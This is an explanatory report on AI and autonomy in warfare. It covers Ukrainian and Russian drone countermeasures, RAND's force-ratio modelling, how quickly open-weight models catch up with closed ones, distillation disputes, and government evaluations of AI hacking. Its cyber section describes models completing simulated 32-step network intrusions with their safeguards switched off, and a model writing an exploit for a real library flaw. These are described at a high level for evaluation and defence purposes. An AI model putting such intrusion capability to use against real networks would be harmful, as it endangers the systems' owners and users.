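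Hundreds of linked listening stations can follow a Russian Shahed attack drone across a province. A single station would be of little use, because a Shahed covers 4.8 km in about a minute and a half. Britain's concrete sound mirrors were similarly limited, because they stood on the coast and gave only one warning.

Sensors have also changed how armies move. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes a battlefield where drones, satellites and networks make surprise difficult. In May 2023 Ukrainian forces counted 470 Russian tanks on the southern front alone. Between 1 and 24 August 2025 they detected 23 within 70 km of the entire front line. Losses explain some of the difference, and some tanks were presumably hidden. But a tank that has to stay hidden is not much use in an attack, so the side searching for them still gained something.

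Watling also found that reconnaissance drones fly badly in strong wind and that many get shot down, so a unit can sometimes blind its opponent for a while in one place. Ukraine's best assault units attack in bad weather, or at hours when the ground and vehicles are about equally warm and thermal cameras work poorly. These old methods don't need AI. There is little public evidence so far that anyone has used the kind of automated deception Geist and Blumenthal described.

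### How image recognition does in tests

Software that recognises targets learns from examples, and it can fail when a target looks different from them. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at CNAS, describes a test that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran with eight US marines. Engineers spent several days training a camera system to detect the marines as they walked about. The marines then tried to reach it unnoticed, and all eight succeeded by using simple disguises and odd ways of moving.

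In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described a program trained to find a missile from one angle. When testers showed it several missiles from another angle, it was right only about 25% of the time, though its confidence score was 90%. This happened without any change to the missiles or any attempt to fool the program.

Reported results from Ukraine are better. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that the software used there can see through decoys and camouflage that fool people, and that in combat it now recognises targets from an average of 1 km, up from 300 m. These findings come mostly from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who had a commercial interest in the software. The study also reports that the software needs constant new data as the enemy changes its methods, and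 still has trouble with camouflaged and fast-moving targets.

Software can miss something that any person would notice, but this weakness may be easy to fix. Engineers who learn that a new decoy works can add pictures of it to the training data and update the drones, perhaps in days. Nobody can make a GPS satellite's signal much stronger that quickly. Until the update arrives, though, a decoy that fools one drone should fool thousands of others running the same software.

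### RAND's three battlefield contests

The widest public study of these questions is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) wrote for the RAND Corporation in January. They call it a preliminary assessment. It examines how AI would change four basic contests in warfare: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against delegated command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. In the cyber contest, they expect AI to help defenders by making new software less buggy.

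The main assumption is that AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck. If so, any army can have as many competent pilots and analysts as its computers can run, while aircraft, money and information remain scarce.

To weigh numbers against quality, the study uses Lanchester's square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. The law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, so each side loses aircraft at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are. A larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets, so a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs nine times the quality to match its opponent.

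ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the study's example, in which 300 fighters with a nine-to-one advantage in lethality meet 950 cheaper drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. The number of surviving drones is the square root of the difference, about 304, which means the drone side loses about 646 aircraft to destroy 300.

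That trade makes sense because the drones are much cheaper. The study estimates that a Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. The 950 drones would therefore cost as much as 202 J-20s, a third less than the force they beat. For the price of 300 J-20s, a country could buy 1,410 drones, and each J-20 would need to be 22 times as good as a drone to match them. Robotic aircraft also save money in peacetime because they have no pilots to train and can be stored for years, like missiles.

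The result depends heavily on the assumption that all 950 drones can fight at once. Here is the same battle fought in three ways:

| How the drones fight | Fighters left | Drones left |
|---|---|---|
| All 950 at once | 0 | About 304 |
| Three equal waves, one after another | About 238 | 0 |
| A series of one-against-one duels | About 194 | 0 |

A stealth fighter that detects the drones first can often choose when to fight and when to leave, so the real battle is more like the second or third row. Cheap drones also tend to have shorter range and weaker sensors, so getting 950 of them to the same place at once over the Pacific would be hard. The study's case for mass is strongest where the fighting is near the bases of the side with more drones.

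The nine-to-one figure comes from the German Me 262 jet's advantage over the American P-51D, a propeller fighter, in 1944–45. The RAND team thinks this is probably about the best that one side can do against a capable opponent. One pair of aircraft is weak evidence for an upper limit, especially since the two sides' pilots and fuel supplies were so unequal by 1945. If the limit were higher, the number of drones needed would rise only with its square root. At 25 to one, 300 fighters would tie with 1,500 drones, which would cost slightly more than the fighters.

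Heitzenrater and colleagues argue that hiders have the advantage over finders. Geist is one of the seven, so this partly repeats the 2019 argument. They add that combining data from many sensors belongs to a class of problems, called NP-hard, for which nobody knows a method that is always both exact and fast. They also point out that even a superintelligent machine can't analyse information it doesn't have. The point about missing information seems stronger than the one about NP-hard problems, because a commander doesn't need the exact answer, and approximate methods solve many such problems well enough in practice, including planning delivery routes.

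The study predicts that armies will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local units choose how to achieve them, rather than hand all decisions to a single machine general or to autonomous swarms. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't, and AI would help both without removing that difference. Jamming is another reason for delegation. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that most future operations will have poor connections or none, and a swarm that needs constant orders from the rear would stop working in those conditions.

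### Ukraine: the link, the cable and the lock

The war in Ukraine has tested some of this on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into a target using video from a nose camera. Ukraine adapted them from racing drones in 2022, and Russia followed within about a year. Small drones now cause around 80% of casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026).

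The radio link between an FPV drone and its pilot was the obvious weak point. When the drone nears its target, the pilot may be 10 km away and the jammer on the target only 200 m away. The jammer is then 50 times closer, so at equal power its signal is 2,500 times stronger than the pilot's. By 2024 both sides had put jammers on vehicles and in trenches along much of the front. CSIS gives a success rate of 10 to 20% for drones that a pilot steers all the way. The rate is low mainly because of jamming, but also because some pilots are unskilled.

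From the spring of 2024, Russia countered jamming by flying some drones that trailed a thin optical fibre, which carried the commands and video as light. Jammers have no effect on these drones, and Forces News notes that they are also harder to detect because they emit no radio signal. By that August they were doing serious damage in the Kursk region. Ukrainian makers had their own versions by the end of the year, and Lowy Institute's *Fibre-optic drones reshape Ukraine's technological war* shows Ukrainian soldiers testing one with a grenade warhead in June 2025.

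Fibre-optic cable protects drones from jamming but makes them dependent on commercial suppliers. Both sides buy most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers, and the price of a 50 km spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500. A radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350, so the long-range fibre version costs about eight times as much. If the radio drone hits 10% of the time, the fibre drone has to hit about 81% of the time to match its cost per hit. If the radio drone hits 20% of the time, the fibre drone costs more per hit even if it never misses. Shorter spools are cheaper, and a drone that always gets through jamming may be worth the money against a valuable target.

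Sources disagree on whether Russia or Ukraine relies more on fibre-optic drones. The Kyiv Independent says Russia does by a wide margin, while StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) says 32% of Ukrainian drones use fibre, compared with 24% of Russian ones. The Kyiv Independent's account is probably more reliable, because it interviewed drone pilots and StrategyPage gives no source for its numbers.

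Ukraine put more effort into a different answer to jamming, which operators call pixel lock. The pilot picks out a target on the screen, and software on the drone then keeps the target in the middle of the picture and steers towards it. After that, the attack no longer depends on the link to the pilot. The software has to lock on before the link is cut, so lock-on distance matters a great deal. If a jammer cuts the link 500 m from the target, a drone that can lock on from 1 km can already have done so, but one that has to be within 300 m cannot lock on in time.

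CSIS reports that onboard guidance of this kind raises the success rate to 70 or 80%, so hitting a target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. That is consistent with an earlier success rate of 10 to 20%, at which a hit takes five to ten attempts on average. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built. According to Trench Art, a military newsletter, large-scale use of such guidance began in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on longer-range ones.

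Experienced pilots were less impressed with pixel lock. An officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling in August 2025 that his pilots would never use it if they could keep the video feed, because it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets. It worked well only against targets with a regular outline, such as antennas, air defence systems and other drones.

Both accounts can be true. CSIS's 10 to 20% hit rate includes beginners and pilots who lost their signal, and its 70 to 80% rate counts hits within a "reasonable radius" of the target, a loose standard. Suppose a good pilot hits 60% of the time with a working link and never without one, and pixel lock hits 40% of the time regardless. The pilot does better until jamming cuts the link on more than a third of flights. Pixel lock helps most where jamming is heavy and pilots are new. CSIS found that soldiers could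 learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

The longer-range drones have made a bigger difference. The American-designed Hornet costs about $5,000, flies up to 200 km and partly guides itself to targets. RSIS (2026) counts 130 strikes by drones of this class on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. According to a Ukrainian drone operator quoted by the Kyiv Independent, Russian depots that used to be 60 to 80 km behind the front have moved back to 100 km or more.

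### Nets, armour and interceptors

Jamming has little effect on a drone that has already locked on to its target, but nets work as well as before. Ukrainian gunners dig their howitzers into tree lines and surround them with mesh, which they open only to fire. Watling judges that forces can easily protect fixed positions from FPV drones. Tanks with added protection can survive 10 to 15 hits with damage that crews can repair. Landing that many hits takes 50 to 150 drones at a 10 to 20% success rate, and 13 to 21 at the 70 to 80% rate achieved with guidance. Guidance has therefore cut the number of drones needed to stop a tank several times over, but added protection still makes tanks much harder to stop.

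FPV pilots are also vulnerable on the ground because they have to stay still while they fly, even with fibre-optic drones. Russia has systematically hunted them with artillery and glide bombs to push them further from the front.

Interceptor drones are the newest counter to attack drones. On 13 and 14 May 2026 Russia launched 1,567 attack drones at Ukraine, whose air force said it shot down or suppressed 1,473 of them, or 94%. An adviser to the defence minister credited interceptor drones with downing about 30% of the attackers. The Sting, a 3D-printed interceptor that accounted for more than 300, costs about $2,300, while the simplest Shahed costs at least $35,000. Even using 15 Stings to destroy each Shahed, Ukraine would spend slightly less than Russia. Interceptor drones therefore pass Paul Nitze's test that adding defence should cost less than adding offence, which missile defence has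 never come close to passing.

These are Ukrainian figures, and "suppressed" includes drones that jamming sent astray. Russia also mixes cheap decoy drones into its raids, and using an interceptor against a decoy is a much worse bargain. Still, the margin would remain even if the figures were considerably exaggerated. About 94 drones got through, but most Shaheds carry only 50 to 90 kg of explosive.

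Russia's defences have done about as well with more conventional weapons. When Ukraine sent 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-protected target, around 10 arrived, often doing negligible damage, according to a RUSI finding quoted by Euromaidan Press (2025). At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, Ukraine spent between $200,000 and $1.2 million for each one that arrived. The balance shifted in the spring of 2026, after Ukraine's middle-range drones began destroying the air defences. The Centre for Information Resilience, which verifies footage from the war, tracked attacks on nearly 80 air defence and jamming systems in March and April. In May, Ukrainian drones hit an oil refinery in Moscow.

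### Who copied what

| Step | First used at scale | Result | Copied by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drones | Ukraine, 2022–23 | 10–20% success by 2024 | Within about a year |
| Jamming the link | Both, 2023 | Main cause of the low success rate | Developed in parallel |
| Fibre-optic control | Russia, 2024 | Immune to jamming, costly at long range | Within about a year |
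| Onboard guidance | Ukraine, 2025 | 70–80% claimed, pilots disagree | Too early to say |
| Interceptor drones | Ukraine, 2025–26 | About 30% of one large raid | Too early to say |

Drone hardware has spread fast. Ukrainian officials and manufacturers told CSIS that an enemy can copy a drone's design within weeks. Watling found that Russia had also reduced Ukraine's advantage by copying its drone tactics, and Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks Russia had closed the gap by 2025 but never moved ahead.

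Organisations were harder to copy. Ukraine created a separate drone service in 2024 and Russia did the same in late 2025. Russia had 80,000 soldiers in drone units, according to Ukrainian intelligence, and planned to double the number within the year. But a recruiting drive among students reached only 16% of its target in four months, because few educated Russians trusted the army not to use them as assault infantry. The new service also took drones and pilots away from ordinary brigades. Horowitz's theory of adoption would predict these problems for an army that has money but lacks flexibility. They are also slight evidence for RAND's view that delegated command will last.

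Part of Ukraine's recovery came neither from copying nor from countering, but from Russian forces largely losing access to Starlink early in 2026. Both armies had used Starlink, an American satellite internet service, to control drones. Lee called the loss game changing. Starlink is almost impossible to jam, but the company that runs it can cut off a user, and Russia has no comparable service.

Ukraine has tried harder to protect its drones' guidance software than any other part. CSIS reports that manufacturers encrypt it, which makes captured drones difficult to reverse engineer and considerably slows Russian copying. No one has published how long this delay lasts. Encryption doesn't stop Russia from writing its own software, and the materials for doing so are easy to get. Ukrainian engineers start from free computer-vision software and train small models on small sets of images, some from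 social media.

Emily Goldman, now a cyber strategist at the US National Security Agency, predicted in 1999 that software would spread faster than industrial weapons had. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) write that AI technologies are "diffusing widely" among military and intelligence users. The models on Ukrainian drones are small enough to run on a cheap chip, so they are about the easiest kind of AI to copy.

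## 2023 to 2026: how quickly AI models have been copied

The guidance software on a Ukrainian drone is small, and engineers can build it from free parts. The models at the centre of the rivalry between the United States and China are much larger, and training one takes a data centre full of specialised chips. They write software, analyse documents and find security flaws. The strongest come from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which let customers use them over the internet but not download them.

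Other companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. In 2026 the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese, including DeepSeek's, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM, so the time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how quickly China catches up with an American lead.

### The lag in months

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match it on a machine-learning test called WeirdML. The next big advance was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, a capable open-weight reasoning model, though it had not fully caught up.

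Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test scores into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months, or about 7 points.

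Epoch's rule favors open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher index score, the lag grows to six months.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the rule can matter. It scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by the stricter rule Kimi was at least five months behind. If gaps of up to three points count as ties, the first model ahead of Kimi was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3 and came out on 5 February, only about eleven weeks earlier. China's closed models were not obviously better, since a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2.

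The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of AI models by giving each one five attempts at each of 70 tasks. It matched each open-weight model to a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released that February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

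AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. It also said the results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large gains in hacking skill that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April.

The two methods also differ in that AISI measures the lag from release to release, while Epoch averages it over every day. If a new open-weight model arrives every two months and is four months behind at release, the lag grows to six months before the next one arrives, and the daily average is five months.

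Later measurements fall in much the same range. CAISI, a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Opus 4.6 on cyber. In October, Barry reported Epoch AI's figure for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch's *Open-weight models* also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

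| Source | Period or date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
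| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Test scores | 93 days for the closest model |

### Why the real lag is probably longer

Companies can tune a model to do well on public tests, and open-weight developers seem to do this more. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't train on. It concludes that public tests understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months might really be seven or eight.

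CAISI found that GLM-5.2 came close to GPT-5.5 on a public set of software problems, scoring 75% to GPT-5.5's 81%. On a private test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

Some of that difference may be because the private test is harder. Easy tests hide gaps between models. On one set of school mathematics problems, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The LessWrong post also notes that people who run private tests often use open-weight models through outside companies, whose versions may work less well. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

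Unreleased models are harder to account for, because Epoch can score a model only if enough public results exist, and companies don't always release their best ones. Suppose a leader releases a model three months after finishing it, and a follower releases its own one month after finishing it. If the follower's release comes four months after the leader's, the follower finished its model six months after the leader did.

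### How a model spreads

Some copying needs only published research, or just the knowledge that something works. Hiroshima, for instance, showed Soviet physicists that an atomic bomb could work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team got close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI's o1 appeared, several laboratories built reasoning models within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained one of them, R1, with about a tenth of the computing used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

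When a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no lag, because a rival can download the model the day it comes out. American companies can download Chinese models too, and Epoch stresses that ideas and researchers move in both directions.

Stealing a model could be almost as fast. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever stole the weights would need only the chips to run them, whereas a country that steals the plans for a stealth fighter still has to build the plane.

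### Distillation and the accusations

In distillation, a company has a stronger model answer many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This takes surprisingly little data. Epoch reports that about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. MiniMax, another Chinese company, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

Smaller copies perform worse. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, answered 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25%.

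American laboratories have complained about distillation since at least January 2025, when OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Google has said that someone prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to learn how it worked, according to Fast Company Middle East. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable. He also said Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips covered by American export controls.

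Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the accusers hold the records of who asked their models what. Companies also routinely distil their own models. OpenAI, for example, distils its large models into cheaper "mini" versions.

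The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers some indirect evidence about copying. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, while the leading American models averaged 76%. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill.

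The pattern may have other causes. The strongest hacking skills are also the newest, so any follower would probably get them last. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, trailing by about four months on cyber and six months overall. Still, if The Decoder is right, a lead in abilities that companies block could last longer than a lead in other abilities.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar gap on the simulated network attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so their scores reflect abilities that ordinary customers and anyone distilling the models could not have used.

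### Chips, export controls and withheld models

A follower also needs computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch doubts that copying can make up for this. A company that learned every secret of a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

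Epoch guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing several times smaller but doesn't remove it. For example, if distillation cut the computing a follower needed to a quarter, the disadvantage would still be two and a half to one.

American export controls aim to maintain that disadvantage by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies have got around them partly by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 that the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on such rentals. Zhipu had reportedly delayed its releases as a result, while data centres in the region had spare capacity. DeepSeek is moving some of its work to chips made by China's Huawei. Smuggling and progress in Chinese chip-making could also weaken the controls.

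The leaders have also made distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is valuable training material, and companies increasingly hide it. Tom's Hardware suggested that chip curbs and these defences together could widen the gap from between three and six months to as much as nine, but none of the general lags measured in 2026 is that long.

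Some models are not on open sale. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only some business customers and organisations that Anthropic has verified can use it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from that month, all of them closed, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. If more Chinese companies close their best models, the lag of open-weight models will become a poor measure of China's position.

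### Do AI leads fade or grow?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI leads fade too quickly to be worth much. He is a law professor who opposes scrapping safety rules to win a race, and his main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. At that rate the gap would have closed within another four months, but it didn't, and in 2026 the best open-weight models were still behind the best closed models on every measurement.

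The opposing view is that computing power will widen the gap. Tang Jie, who leads the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, has said it may already be widening, a claim he has little commercial reason to make. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years but is less sure about later years. The gap could widen further if the leaders use their models to speed up their own research.

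The measurements don't yet fully support either view. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, yet Raschka put the same Chinese model only 93 days behind. Both can be right, because the American companies released stronger models in November, and a lead can be large in points but only a few weeks old. The effect of the new chip rules may also take time to appear, since models that came out in late 2026 may have finished training before the rules changed.

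Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Since 2024, followers have matched each model within months, far faster than the Soviet Union copied the atomic bomb or China copied the stealth fighter, but the leader has usually released a better one by then.

### Having a model and using it

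These lags measure only how long a rival takes to get a similar model. The time its armed forces then take to use it depends on what Horowitz calls adoption capacity.

Open-weight models greatly reduce the money required. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and estimated that GLM-5.2 would cost $6.12. The organisational change is still substantial, because an army has to connect the model to its own data and secret networks, train people to check its answers, and decide who may act on them. By Horowitz's theory, that favours flexible organisations over rich ones. R1 received a lot of attention, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, though a model can attract attention long before it is useful.

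Suppose two armies download the same model, which identifies a target correctly 90% of the time. One army acts on 80% of the model's reports before the target moves. The other passes reports through several headquarters and acts on only 20% in time. The quick army strikes 72% of its targets and the slow one 18%. A model that was right 99% of the time would raise the slow army's figure only to about 20%. The United States had a similar problem at Pearl Harbor, where radar detected the approaching Japanese aircraft but the officer who received the report did not act on it.

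Scholars have proposed a general form of this idea about cyber conflict, that advantage comes from using capabilities rather than possessing them (listed in Lohn, 2025, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*).

A copied open-weight model has one practical advantage over the closed original, because an army can run it on its own computers without an internet connection and the developer can't withdraw it. The company behind a closed model could cut off an army that depends on it, as SpaceX could cut off Russian drone crews using Starlink.

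The follower could therefore use a capability first. If American forces took 18 months to bring a new model into service, and Chinese forces got a comparable model four months later but needed only 12 months to adopt it, the Chinese would have theirs in service two months earlier.

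## 2025 to 2026: AI in cyber attack and cyber defence

Hacking is one of the few military uses of AI that outsiders can measure. Researchers can build a network, set a model to attack it and count how often it gets in. They can also count how many flaws a model finds in real software and how many of those are fixed. Hacking is therefore the best-documented test so far of whether defenders with AI can cancel an attacker's lead in AI.

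### One skill, two uses

All large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider do things the programmer never intended, such as reading private files. Attackers and defenders find these flaws in the same way, by reading the code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. Whoever finds one can then write an exploit that uses it or a patch that removes it.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model built an exploit that would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

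A patch is an unusually strong countermeasure because it removes the flaw. Even a highly skilled attacker can then respond only by finding another one. Jamming, by contrast, can be overcome with better equipment. When Ukraine grouped enough jammers together to defeat a four-element antenna, Russia fitted eight elements and recovered much of its accuracy.

Each patch removes only one flaw, though, and only on machines whose owners install it. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. So the industry conventionally keeps the details of a new flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out.

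A patch protects the leader's rivals too. If an American company fixes a flaw in software that Chinese ministries use, American hackers can no longer exploit that flaw to break in. The more a leader uses AI to repair widely used software, the less useful its lead in attack becomes.

### Measuring the attackers

Britain's AISI tests AI hacking on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates the 32-step attack on which AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones. The attack runs from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus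 4.6.

In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April. It also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which the first version had failed to solve. With so few attempts, the rise could partly be luck, but solving a second range is harder to explain by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so another American company had matched the April result within weeks.

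AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend.

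Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could manage tasks of about 16 minutes. If that length had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have taken almost two years to reach eight hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are weak evidence of a trend, and AISI had timed human experts on only a few of them. But AISI also limited the models to fairly little computing per task, so the results understate what they can do.

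AISI spent five months building its next range, Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

| Result published | Range | Model | Solved |
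|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

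A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A thousand attempts at that price would cost $168,000, less than a single $300,000 Excalibur hit in January 2023.

### What the simulated networks lacked

The Last Ones had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model started inside the network, so it never had to break in. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

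Zero Energy was better protected. Its machines ran software that blocked suspicious activity, but no person or AI system was there to respond. AISI had switched off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September onwards. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the testers had disabled the models' own safeguards against hacking.

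AISI, however, called its result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and thinks a larger budget or a human helper could improve on it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, but that the test was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

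Such a team could greatly reduce the chance that a long attack succeeds. Suppose it has a 5% chance of noticing each of 32 steps, and throws the attacker out when it does. The attacker would then get through all 32 unnoticed only 19% of the time. A model that would otherwise succeed in 60% of attempts, as the newer Mythos Preview did, would succeed in about 12%. AISI said in April that it wanted to build ranges with real-time defenders, but Zero Energy still had none, so the true figure is unknown.

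### Vetted users first

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners who build or maintain important software, instead of putting the model on general sale. It reasoned that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model, and that other companies would soon have one as good. Until then, the partners could find and fix flaws in their own software.

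Project Glasswing is a staged release, meant to give software companies early notice. British gunners mastered the V-1 in eleven weeks partly because intelligence had warned of it the year before. By early June Anthropic was widening the project (Davison 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). About 150 more organisations joined, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Anthropic also lets security professionals it has verified use its public models without some of the usual restrictions.

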